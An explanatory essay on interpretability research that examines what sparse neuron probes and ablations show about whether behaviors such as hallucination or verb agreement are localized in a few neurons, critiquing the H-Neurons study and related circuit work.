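# What sparse predictive subsets of neurons tell us about how behavior is localized

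## Neurons, sparse probes and what "localized" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of such networks, partly to find out which components produce a given behavior. They often find that a handful of neurons, the network's internal units, out of several hundred thousand are enough to predict whether the model will behave in a certain way. For example, *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than one neuron in a thousand could predict hallucination, the production of plausible but false answers. Saying that a behavior is "localized" in such neurons can mean several things, some of them much stronger claims than others, and evidence for one may not establish the others.

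### Neurons in the feed-forward layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two parts each. The attention part moves information between token positions, and the feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then processes each position separately. Both parts read from a running vector called the residual stream and add their output back to it.

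In the models that Gao and colleagues studied, the feed-forward part first multiplies the incoming vector x by two matrices, G and U, which gives two longer vectors. It applies a nonlinear function σ to the first and multiplies the two together entry by entry:

z = σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)

A third matrix, the down-projection D, then brings the result back to the original length: h = Dz. A neuron is one coordinate of z, and its activation is the value of that coordinate at a given token. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers with 10,240 neurons each, or 348,160 in total, according to *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026).

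Each neuron has its own column in D, and the layer's output is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. A very active neuron can therefore contribute little if its column is short. Gao and colleagues correct for this with a score called CETT, which is the length of the vector that one neuron adds at a token, divided by the length of the layer's whole output.

We count coordinates of z rather than h because the operations that produce z act on each coordinate separately, which gives some reason to expect individual coordinates to mean something. This makes the basis of z a privileged basis, which h lacks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits, the subgraphs of a model's components and connections that carry out a task, for matching a verb to its subject. Circuits built from coordinates of z were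 about 100 times smaller than those built from coordinates of h, so how sparse a behavior looks depends partly on where one measures it.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to predict a property of the input or the output. A linear probe multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. Training adjusts the probe's weights but not the model's.

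A linear probe on all 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B, trained on a few thousand labeled examples, has far more weights than data, so many weightings will fit the examples. A sparse probe narrows the choice by using only a few neurons. One way to train one is with an L1 penalty, a term added to the training loss in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights, which drives most weights to exactly zero. The other is to set a fixed limit of k neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) takes this second approach. Finding the best k neurons is computationally hard in general. Gemma 3 4B has about 7 × 10^48 possible sets of ten. For small k, Gurnee and colleagues could prove their selection optimal, but only among neurons that had passed an initial filter.

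The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random case where the behavior occurs above a random case where it does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information about the behavior, but not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats this disconnect between probe and model as a main limitation of the method. Brain research has the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only a subset of those representations predicted how people categorized the object. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about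 which components matter.

### Ablation

To test such a hypothesis, researchers change the neurons' activations and observe how the output changes. Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with another value. Zero ablation sets it to zero, which is simple, but zero has no special meaning for most neurons and can push the model into states that never occur in normal use. Mean ablation substitutes the neuron's average over a dataset, and resample ablation substitutes its value on a different input. In patching, the researcher chooses that input so that the new value carries specific information into the run, for instance by using a question that differs in a single fact. A gentler intervention scales the activation up or down.

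These methods remove different things. Mean and resample ablation delete what varies across the inputs and preserve what is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives a clear example from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answering questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the model's margin in favor of the right answer by 27%, but giving them their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The model relied on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and there was no evidence that the signal carried information about the particular question.

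### How neurons can share information

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions in activation space. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that neurons also look polysemantic without superposition, when features do not overlap but lie at an angle to the neuron axes.

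In a distributed code, many neurons each carry part of the information. A system is redundant if several different subsets of neurons are each sufficient alone for the same prediction or effect. Hu and colleagues describe a partly redundant system in mice, in which a motor area in each half of the brain shows preparatory activity before a planned movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern soon recovered with help from the other, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due.

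### Five claims behind one word

Someone who calls a behavior localized in a set of neurons may mean any of the following:

- Prediction: a probe that reads only this set predicts the behavior.
- Compactness: this small set predicts it about as well as all the neurons do.
- Influence: changing the set changes the behavior.
- Necessity: the behavior fails without the set.
- Uniqueness: no other set would do, whether for predicting the behavior or for controlling it.

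Prediction and compactness are both claims about what a probe can decode. A claim of compactness also requires comparing the subset with the full set of neurons, because an AUROC of 0.80 from ten neurons is weaker evidence of compactness if the full set reaches 0.95.

Showing that a set of components influences a behavior requires an intervention and a control, because damage to any part of a network may hurt its performance. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablate the selected components, then ablate a random set of the same size and composition. They report how much more accuracy is lost in the first case, as a share of the original accuracy. They call this quantity necessity, but a small positive value shows only that the set has some influence, and the behavior may survive without it.

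A component can influence a behavior without being necessary for it. Hu and colleagues recount that suddenly silencing one song region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, but that the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the distinction with logic gates. Suppose that an output appears if component A or component B is active. Ablating A alone does nothing, because B still works, but patching an active A into a run where both were off switches the output on. Each component is therefore sufficient but not necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version for a simplified model, in which the effect of patching a component in and the effect of ablating it depend on different quantities, and neither bounds the other.

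Now suppose that the output needs both A and B, so ablating either one stops it. A researcher who tested only A would find it necessary and might call it the site of the behavior, and one who tested only B might say the same of B. So a set of neurons can be necessary without being unique. Uniqueness is also the hardest of the five to establish, because it is a claim about all the sets nobody has tried, and a single good alternative refutes it. Unique localization is the strong claim that the behavior depends on these particular neurons and that no others could take their place.

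Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits on three separate criteria: whether the circuit alone preserves the behavior, whether removing it eliminates the behavior, and whether it contains no superfluous connections. Two circuits that programmers had built into a model by hand met all three. Of the four that researchers had discovered in trained transformers, one met two criteria, one met one, and two met none. Researchers do not always make such distinctions clear in their papers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. They attributed this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

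### An invented example

Suppose a model has 10,000 neurons, and 100 of them respond to the same internal signal, which indicates that the model has no stored answer to the question. Each of the 100 is active when the signal is present and silent when it is absent, but each errs independently on one input in ten. A later layer counts how many are active, and the model makes up an answer whenever the count exceeds 50.

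A probe limited to three neurons can take a majority vote among any three of the 100 and be right about 97% of the time. Prediction therefore holds, and compactness very nearly holds. Uniqueness fails because the group contains 161,700 different trios, all equally good in the long run, and which one the probe returns depends on chance variation in the training sample. If a researcher then sets the chosen three to zero, about 87 neurons remain active on a typical unfamiliar question, down from 90. That is still far above 50, so the model still makes up its answer, and both influence and necessity fail.

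If the chance of a made-up answer instead rises in proportion to the count, with no threshold, ablating the chosen trio lowers that chance by about 3%, a real effect that a large enough experiment would detect. The usual control, ablating three neurons drawn at random from the whole model, would have no effect in about 97 draws out of 100, because all three would fall outside the group. The researcher would then have a predictive set, a causal effect and a clean control, even though any other trio from the 100 would have given the same results.

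### Four readings of a sparse predictive set

When a sparse probe finds a small set of neurons that predicts a behavior well, the result has four main readings. The mechanism reading is that these neurons are the part of the model that produces the behavior. The regularization reading is that the set results from the sparsity penalty, which keeps some correlated neurons and drops others that carry much the same signal. The distributed reading is that many neurons produce the behavior together, and a few are enough to predict it. The redundancy reading is that many other subsets would predict the behavior equally well.

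Three tests can help decide between them: retraining the probe on a fresh sample of the same data, training it on new data such as a different set of questions, and ablating the selected neurons. The standard measure for the first two is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two sets of ten neurons that share five have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33.

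| Reading | Retraining the probe | New data | Ablating the selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Mostly the same neurons return | The same neurons return wherever the same behavior occurs | The behavior fails or drops sharply, and more than after ablating correlated neurons |
| Regularization | Correlated neurons replace one another while accuracy holds | The selection shifts as the correlations shift | No more effect than ablating correlated neurons outside the set |
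| Distributed | Partial overlap at most; larger sets predict better | The old probe keeps some accuracy; a new one selects a different sample of neurons | A small effect that grows with the number of neurons |
| Redundancy | Different sets return with similar accuracy | Any of the adequate sets may return | Little effect as long as another adequate set remains intact |

No single column is enough to choose between the readings. High overlap supports the mechanism reading but doesn't prove it, since a probe might return the same neuron every time only because that neuron is slightly less noisy than an equally important neighbor. Low overlap is evidence against unique localization, but it fits all three of the other readings. A weak ablation effect is also ambiguous. Some less common comparisons are more informative, such as ablating the selected neurons' closest correlates, or removing the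 selected neurons from the data and training a second probe on the rest.

Several of these readings can be correct at once. The regularization reading is about how the probe selected neurons, while the distributed and redundancy readings are about how the model is organized, and all three are correct in the invented example. The mechanism reading conflicts with them only if it means that the behavior is localized uniquely in the selected neurons. A weaker version, in which those neurons are one working part among several, is compatible with a good deal of redundancy.

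## The case that the predictive neurons are the mechanism: hallucination neurons

*H-Neurons* contains the most direct argument for the mechanism reading. Gao and colleagues study six open models from Google (Gemma 3 4B and 27B), Mistral (Mistral-7B and Mistral-Small-24B) and Meta (Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B). They claim that a small set of neurons, which they call H-Neurons, predicts when a model will hallucinate, that scaling these neurons up or down changes how readily the model goes along with a request, and that the neurons are already present before instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They explain this as a general tendency, encoded in these neurons, to give the user a compliant answer, which leads to hallucination when the model doesn't know the correct one.

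### Always-right and always-wrong questions

The experiment uses TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. The model answers each question ten times, sampled with enough randomness that the answers can differ. Gao and colleagues keep a question only if all ten answers are correct or all ten are wrong, and they collect 1,000 of each kind. They leave out questions that the model declined to answer. Ten wrong answers in a row are stronger evidence of something stable in the model than a single wrong answer, which may be an accident of sampling.

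This filter makes the contrast cleaner but limits what it can show. The model gave an answer in both groups, and the groups differ in whether it knew the right one. Neither group includes unfamiliar questions on which the model admitted its ignorance. The training data therefore can't distinguish a neuron that signals "no stored answer" from one that pushes the model to answer anyway. If anything, the design is more likely to find the "no stored answer" kind, because a neuron that pushed equally hard for an answer to every question would look the same in both groups. Evidence that H-Neurons encode compliance has to come from the later experiments, in which the researchers change the neurons' activations.

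Next, GPT-4o marks which tokens in each response contain the factual claim. In "The answer is Lisbon", for example, only the tokens for "Lisbon" count as answer tokens. Gao and colleagues reason that the rest is mostly grammatical filler, which would dilute the signal. They note in their code documentation that probes trained on the exact answer tokens were more accurate.

### A score for each neuron

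The probe reads CETT scores instead of raw activations. With z_j for the activation of neuron j, d_j for its column in the down-projection and h for the layer's output, the score is

CETT_j = |z_j| · ‖d_j‖ / ‖h‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector.

CETT stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". In *ReLU² Wins*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) wanted to reduce the computation needed to run a model by skipping neurons that hardly matter at a given token. To measure the error from leaving out all the neurons below some threshold, they added up those neurons' outputs and divided the length of the sum by the length of the layer's output. In Llama 2 7B, they could skip about 70% of the neurons with a CETT of 0.2 and a performance loss of about 1%. Gao and colleagues apply the same ratio to one neuron at a time.

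They describe the result as a measure of causal efficacy, which overstates what it measures. CETT measures a neuron's contribution only within its own layer. It also ignores direction, so a neuron that pushes hard toward an answer gets the same score as one that pushes equally hard away from it. The scores are not shares of a total either. If one neuron adds a vector of length 3, another adds a vector of length 2 in the opposite direction, and nothing else is active, the layer's output has length 1 but the scores are 3 and 2. Scores are also hard to compare across layers. Zhang and colleagues found that neurons in later layers of Llama 2 7B produce larger outputs on average, so a CETT of 0.05 can represent a much longer vector late in the network than early in it.

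CETT can still be a good input for a probe, but a large weight on a neuron's CETT score shows only that the size of the neuron's contribution correlates with hallucination.

### Labels and the sparse probe

Each response yields two lists of scores with one entry per neuron. One list holds the neuron's average CETT over the answer tokens, and the other holds its average over all the remaining tokens. The 2,000 responses therefore give 4,000 training examples. Only the answer-token lists from wrong responses, 1,000 in all, have the label 1. The label is 0 for the answer tokens of correct responses and for the non-answer tokens of every response. (In the first version of the paper the displayed equation gives the 1 to correct answers. That appears to be a slip, since the surrounding text and the documentation of the code both describe the scheme given here.)

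The probe is a logistic regression. It computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·x))

where x is a list of scores, θ holds one weight per neuron and p is the estimated probability of a hallucination. Training minimizes

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ Σ |θ_j|

where y is the label. The last term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength, which Gao and colleagues chose by weighing the probe's accuracy against the damage to the model's trivia performance from suppressing the neurons. The neurons with positive weights are the H-Neurons.

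The non-answer tokens are meant to exclude neurons that respond to grammar or general text quality, and the correct answers to exclude neurons that respond to any factual claim. Gao and colleagues say this forces the classifier to find neurons active specifically on the answer tokens of false responses. That is true of the probe as a whole but need not be true of each neuron in it. Suppose neuron A is active on every answer token, true or false, and neuron B is active throughout any false response, including filler. They are active together only on the answer tokens of false responses, so a probe that adds their activations and requires a high total classifies every case correctly. Both receive positive weights and count as H-Neurons, although A carries no information about truth.

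Counting the training examples also shows why a neuron like A helps. One example in four has the label 1, but among answer-token examples it is one in two, so knowing that a token belongs to an answer doubles the chance that a guess of "hallucination" is right. The code also has a simpler mode that compares only false answers with true ones. Gao and colleagues recommend it for the most accurate detector, as one would expect if a detector trained on the four-way labels uses some of its weights to tell answers from filler. How many of the actual H-Neurons resemble A is unknown. The number matters for the mechanism reading because amplifying a neuron that is active whenever the model gives an answer might well make the model more likely to answer, even if the neuron has nothing to do with falsehood.

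### How many neurons, and how well they predict

The paper gives the size of each set as a share of all feed-forward neurons in parts per thousand. Multiplying by the number of neurons in each model gives approximate counts:

| Model | Layers × neurons per layer | Total neurons | H-Neurons per thousand | Approximate number of H-Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 × 10,240 | 348,160 | 0.10 | 35 |
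| Gemma 3 27B | 62 × 21,504 | 1,333,248 | 0.18 | 240 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 × 14,336 | 458,752 | 0.35 | 160 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 40 × 32,768 | 1,310,720 | 0.01 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 × 14,336 | 458,752 | 0.02 | 9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80 × 28,672 | 2,293,760 | 0.01 | 23 |

The dimensions of the Llama models come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), those of Mistral-7B from *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), and those of an earlier release of Mistral-Small-24B from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). The figures for Gemma 3 27B come from a configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Because of rounding, the smallest counts are rough. A share of 0.01 per thousand in the 70B Llama model could mean anywhere from about 11 to about 34 neurons.

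These sets are very small, and their sizes differ a good deal. Mistral-7B has about 160 H-Neurons and Llama-3.1-8B has about 9, though both models have the same total number of neurons. The two models may differ that much in how they produce hallucinations, but the number of neurons a sparse probe keeps also depends on the penalty and the training data, so the count is a poor guide to the size of any underlying mechanism. Cavus and colleagues, who used stricter labels and a fixed penalty, got 9 neurons for TriviaQA in Gemma 3 4B instead of about 35.

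Gao and colleagues tested the probes on a harder task than the one used in training. The model answers each question only once, so the responses include the unstable cases that the ten-sample filter removed from the training data, and the probe uses only the answer tokens. The test questions come from TriviaQA (new questions), NQ-Open (questions that people typed into a search engine), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and a set of questions about invented entities, which have no correct answer. Gao and colleagues compared the results with those of a probe on an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

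In Mistral-7B, the sparse probe classified 78.4% of the TriviaQA responses correctly, compared with 61.7% for random neurons. Half the test answers were hallucinated, so guessing would score 50%. The probe also outperforms random neurons on other subjects. Cavus and colleagues put the original accuracy gaps in one model family at about 15 percentage points on TriviaQA, 15 on BioASQ and 11 on NQ-Open. The BioASQ result is impressive because its questions are biomedical and the probe was trained only on trivia.

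The H-Neurons do not always predict better than random neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, their accuracy on questions about invented entities was 43.1%, compared with 50.6% for the random neurons. This is a problem for the claim that the H-Neurons are the mechanism. If those nine or so neurons produced hallucinations in general, they should also be active when the model makes up an answer about something that does not exist, which is about as clear a case of hallucination as one could design. The low accuracy may be due to the probe's fixed cutoff. If the neurons' contributions are lower overall on such questions, the probe can rank the responses correctly but still put too many of them on the wrong side of the cutoff. An AUROC for the same test would show whether that happened.

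The detection results and the later experiments also differ slightly in which neurons they use. The formula for p uses every nonzero weight, including any negative ones, which belong to neurons whose activity predicts a correct answer. Only neurons with positive weights count as H-Neurons, and Gao and colleagues manipulated only those. Some of the probe's accuracy may therefore come from neurons they did not manipulate.

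### Turning the neurons up and down

The intervention multiplies each H-Neuron's activation by a factor α between 0 and 3 at every token, just before the down-projection. At 0 the neuron is silent, at 1 nothing changes, and at 3 its activation triples. To justify this, Gao and colleagues work out what scaling does to a neuron's CETT. If h_j is the vector that neuron j adds, the new score is

α‖h_j‖ / ‖h + (α − 1)h_j‖

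and since one neuron contributes very little to the whole layer, the denominator is nearly ‖h‖. The new score is therefore close to α times the old one. This shows that α controls the size of the neuron's contribution in a nearly linear way. It doesn't follow that the behavior will change linearly, because every later layer is nonlinear.

Their hypothesis was that hallucination is one form of over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. They tested it on four benchmarks and defined a compliance rate for each:

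- FalseQA asks questions with a false premise, such as which of the Moon's oceans is deepest. The rate is how often the model answers without correcting the premise.
- FaithEval supplies a passage containing fabricated information and asks a multiple-choice question about it. The rate is how often the model follows the passage instead of what it knows.
- The sycophancy test waits for a correct answer, then has the user express doubt and ask whether the model is sure. The rate is how often the model switches to a wrong answer.
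- The jailbreak test has 390 forbidden requests from 13 areas, each wrapped in a template designed to get around safety training. The rate is how often the response is harmful, with GPT-4o as the judge.

Compliance generally increased with α on all four, though in some models it fluctuated or dipped at intermediate values. In Gemma 3 4B, the smallest of the six, sycophancy rose and then fell as α grew. Gao and colleagues suspect that strong amplification pushes the model's internal states outside their normal range. That is plausible, but it would apply to the increases as well as the dips. They also concede that suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control hallucination effectively, because the model must also remain helpful.

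Three of the four rates could rise simply because the model was getting worse. A damaged model is more likely to miss a false premise, to rely on a passage because it can no longer recall the fact, or to change a right answer to a wrong one at random. The jailbreak result is harder to explain this way, because a harmful response usually has to be coherent to count as harmful. Any fall in compliance when the neurons are turned down is also harder to explain as damage. The choice of control neurons matters a great deal here, as a later section discusses.

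The four benchmarks also don't measure how often the model invents answers to ordinary factual questions, the behavior the probe learned to predict. The link from H-Neurons to hallucination therefore depends on the assumption that hallucination and over-compliance have the same source. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested this link directly in three models and found no significant change in factual hallucination rates, even when they set the neurons to zero.

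### Whether the neurons predate instruction tuning

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces the base model. Instruction tuning comes afterwards. Gao and colleagues used two approaches to investigate which stage H-Neurons come from.

They first took the probes from the instruction-tuned models and applied them to the matching base models without retraining. Base models continue text and don't naturally answer questions, so they added "Answer:" to each prompt and stopped the output at the first line break. They measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on a fixed cutoff, because tuning can shift activations overall and make the old cutoff useless. The probes beat random guessing in all six models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, and in the Mistral models they scored above 0.86 on TriviaQA.

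Gao and colleagues then measured how much tuning had changed each neuron's weights. They computed one minus the cosine similarity between the base and tuned versions of the neuron's up-projection row, did the same for its down-projection column, put both numbers on a common scale and averaged them. They ranked all the neurons by this average, from 0 (changed most) to 1 (changed least). The H-Neurons in Mistral-Small had an average rank of about 0.97, so they were among the neurons that tuning changed least. In the Gemma and Llama models the average ranks were above 0.58, which they report as highly statistically significant.

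The Mistral-Small figure is striking, though it comes from only about 13 neurons. An average of 0.58 is much less striking, since randomly chosen neurons would average 0.5. The measure also leaves out the gate projection, each neuron's third set of weights, which helps determine when the neuron is active.

Guessing is a weak baseline for the transferred probes, because randomly chosen neurons beat it in the tuned Mistral-7B and might beat it in the base model too. The transfer does show that base models already contain information about whether their answers are right, in roughly the same neurons, so instruction tuning is unlikely to have created the signal. It doesn't show whether the base model uses the signal to produce its answers. Testing that would require scaling the neurons in the base model.

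Gao and colleagues suggest that such an early origin could result from training on next-token prediction, which rewards a fluent continuation whether or not it is true. When a question appears in the training text, the model must predict some answer, and it gets no reward for abstaining when it lacks the information. A general disposition to supply an answer would be useful from the start, and tuning would create little pressure to remove it.

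### The argument at its strongest

The best argument that these neurons are the mechanism is that a single hypothesis, that they promote compliant answers, accounts for the detection results, the results on the four benchmarks and the neurons' early origin, which would otherwise each need a separate explanation. Gao and colleagues selected the neurons using only trivia questions. If the probe had just learned a quirk of TriviaQA, such as the obscurity of the people in the questions, the same neurons would be unlikely to work on biomedical questions. They would be even less likely to affect whether a model goes along with a harmful request, since the probe's training data contained no such requests and refusing one has nothing to do with knowing the answer to a trivia question. Yet changing as few as nine neurons out of 458,752 shifted this kind of behavior.

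This argument is reasonable and much stronger than one based on a high probe score alone. Researchers who study correlates of a behavior can rarely test them on several other behaviors that they did not use for selection. Even if neurons like A in the example above make up much of the set, a group of neurons that makes a model more likely to commit to an answer would still be a finding about mechanism.

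The experiments give some reason to think that H-Neurons are among the parts of the model that affect compliance. But they don't show that hallucination requires these neurons, and suppressing them evidently falls well short of eliminating it. As with the trios in the invented example, the argument would hold equally well if the model contained ten other sets of neurons with the same properties.

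### Missing comparisons

The paper does not compare the sparse probe with a dense one that uses all the neurons, which a claim of compactness requires. Gao and colleagues partly address this in the code's documentation, where they write that an L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero, typically raises accuracy by 1 to 3%. If that holds across the six models, the small set captures most of what a linear probe can find, and the claim of compactness is well supported. But the difference could be small for two reasons. The neurons outside the set may carry no information about hallucination, or they may carry the same information as those in the set, so that adding them to the probe would hardly help.

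Training a new probe on Mistral-7B's neurons without the 160 H-Neurons would distinguish these cases. If the new probe reached only 60% accuracy, the original set would be unusually predictive. If it reached 77%, at least two sets would predict about equally well, and the next step would be to scale the second set and see whether compliance changes by as much. Training the probe would take little compute, since the researchers have already recorded the activations.

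Gao and colleagues also did not measure whether probes trained on different data select the same neurons. They selected neurons using TriviaQA and showed that the resulting probe works on other question sets, but a probe trained on BioASQ might have selected different neurons. Cavus and colleagues point out that earlier studies of specialized neurons did measure such overlap, and their own measurements for H-Neurons found only partial overlap. Gao and colleagues could also have tested more directly whether the neurons originate in pretraining by training a new probe on each base model and checking which neurons it selected, instead of reusing the original probe.

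The published results suggest how a second set would perform. In Mistral-7B, 160 neurons drawn at random from 458,752 would share only 0.06 neurons with the H-Neurons on average, so a random set is almost always entirely separate from them. Such a set scored 61.7%, which is 11.7 points better than guessing, while the H-Neurons were 28.4 points better. Random neurons thus achieved about 40% of the improvement without any selection. A separate set chosen by a probe for this purpose should do better.

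A rough calculation indicates how widely the information may be spread. Suppose that every random neuron carried the same small amount of information, independent of the others. The distance between the average probe scores for right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations, would then grow with the square root of the number of neurons. That distance is about 0.6 at the random neurons' accuracy of 61.7% and about 1.6 at the H-Neurons' 78.4%. To match the H-Neurons, a random set would have to be about seven times as large, or some 1,100 neurons, a quarter of one percent of the model. Real neurons are correlated, so the true number is probably higher, and accuracy might level off before reaching 78.4%.

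The H-Neurons could still be the mechanism even if the predictive information is widely spread. Every layer reads from the residual stream, so if a few neurons wrote a strong signal into it, thousands of neurons in later layers might pick up a trace of that signal while doing something else. The random sets would then beat chance because of the H-Neurons. This explanation is easy to test because it predicts that random neurons in layers before the first H-Neuron will do no better than chance, apart from what they pick up from the words of the question and answer. If they do about as well as random neurons from later layers, the signal exists before the H-Neurons could have produced it.

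## Other evidence that a few neurons can carry a behavior

Gao and colleagues did not test whether the H-Neurons can produce hallucinations without the model's other neurons, or whether the other neurons can produce them without the H-Neurons. Researchers have run both tests on simpler behaviors, where the right output is a single word. The results support the mechanism reading better than any existing evidence on hallucination does, though the behaviors are much narrower.

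### About 200 neurons for verb agreement

Arora and colleagues study how the base version of Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". For each of four such templates, they use 300 pairs of sentences to choose neurons and 40 more to test them. The two sentences in a pair differ in whether the subject is singular or plural.

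They score the model by its logit for the right verb form minus its logit for the wrong one. (A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities.) Call this difference m. To test a set of neurons C, they set every neuron outside C to its average over the dataset and measure m(C). They then do the reverse, setting the neurons in C to their averages and leaving the rest alone, which gives m(not C). The two results are placed on a scale that runs from m(∅), with all the neurons at their averages, to m(M), the score of the intact model:

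faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(not C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the model favors "are" by 5 logits when intact and by 1 logit when all its neurons are set to their averages. If C alone gives 4.8 logits, its faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. If the model without C gives 1.2 logits, C's completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.05.

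Ablating every neuron separately would take too many runs, so Arora and colleagues estimate each neuron's effect from gradients, which measure how much m would change for a small change in the neuron's activation. They multiply the gradient by the difference in the neuron's activation between the two sentences of a pair, rank the neurons and keep the top k. One version of this method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over ten points between the two activations. Another, RelP, takes a single gradient from a simplified copy of the model that treats its nonlinear steps as constants. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Integrated gradients did worse with the same number of neurons, so the size of a published circuit depends partly on the selection method, and a better method might find a smaller circuit.

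Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as separate items. A six-token prompt therefore has about 2.75 million candidates in this model, and the circuit includes roughly one in 14,000 of them.

High faithfulness is the causal counterpart of compactness, since the small set produces the behavior about as well as all the neurons do. Low completeness supports both influence and necessity, and it has some bearing on uniqueness. With 200 neurons held at their averages, the rest together could hardly do the task, so the model has no complete backup elsewhere in its feed-forward layers. Nobody has shown anything similar for H-Neurons. There may still be considerable redundancy within the 200, however. If five groups of 40 neurons did the same job and all contributed to the output, the ranking would tend to include all five, and the completeness score would be just as low.

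The result is also limited because the candidates don't include attention layers, so the 200 neurons rely on intact attention to carry information from the subject to the verb. Arora and colleagues also choose a separate circuit for each template, so agreement across all the sentences a model might write could involve many more neurons.

The behavior depends on many more connections than neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues removed the weaker connections between them and had to keep about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness above 80%. Some of the individual neurons are interpretable. One in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages and scores highly at the position of the subject. The highest-scoring neuron in one template, in layer 30, is active in one direction for the English word "it" and in the other for various Russian nouns and pronouns,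 so its role is evidently not limited to English verb agreement.

### Why sparsity depends on where one measures

The same experiments produced the 100-fold gap between circuits built from neurons (the coordinates of z) and circuits built from the coordinates of h. Arora and colleagues found a gap of about the same size in Gemma 2 2B and a substantial one in Gemma 2 9B. The gap needs explaining because only a matrix multiplication separates z from h.

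They hypothesize that the gap arises because z has a privileged basis and h does not. A nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately can favor single neurons. The simplest such function replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the vector (3, −1) into (3, 0). But if we first rotate (3, −1) by 45 degrees, we get about (2.8, 1.4). The function doesn't change these positive numbers, and rotating back returns the original (3, −1). The result therefore depends on the choice of axes. A network can use this function to switch one neuron off without affecting its neighbors, which can make it useful for training to assign a feature to a single neuron.

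No such operation acts on the separate coordinates of h. The model adds h to the residual stream, and later layers apply their own matrices to the stream. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match and get essentially the same model, so little in training favors any particular set of axes. Each neuron's column in the down-projection also generally has a nonzero entry for all 4,096 coordinates of h, so a behavior that depended on a single neuron would look spread over thousands of coordinates to anyone who measured it in h.

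The choice of coordinates also affects which layers seem to matter. The highest-scoring coordinates of h are concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons are spread more evenly through the model.

"Localized" therefore has a definite meaning only relative to a choice of coordinates. Finding that a behavior is spread across the residual stream is not evidence against a small set of neurons carrying it, and a behavior that takes 200 neurons might be a single direction in other coordinates. Many researchers have looked for better coordinates by training sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Arora and colleagues found that neurons give circuits about as sparse as those built from such features, without the errors introduced by approximating part of the model. But a privileged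 basis makes it likely, not certain, that features line up with single neurons, and they may do so for some behaviors and not for others.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also examined a two-step task. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They traced the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct used for this question and found 257 with a sizable effect on the output. Another language model had automatically written descriptions of the neurons. They picked out 23 of the 257 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups with labels such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

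They then multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the labels. Suppressing the "Texas" group, which has only two neurons, made the model name the capitals of other states.

The model still named a capital, but for the wrong state. This is hard to explain as general damage, because a damaged model might repeat the question or name a random city. Arora and colleagues also scaled a single layer 23 neuron from the "say a capital" group by factors from 0 to 2. For most of the 50 such questions they tested, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

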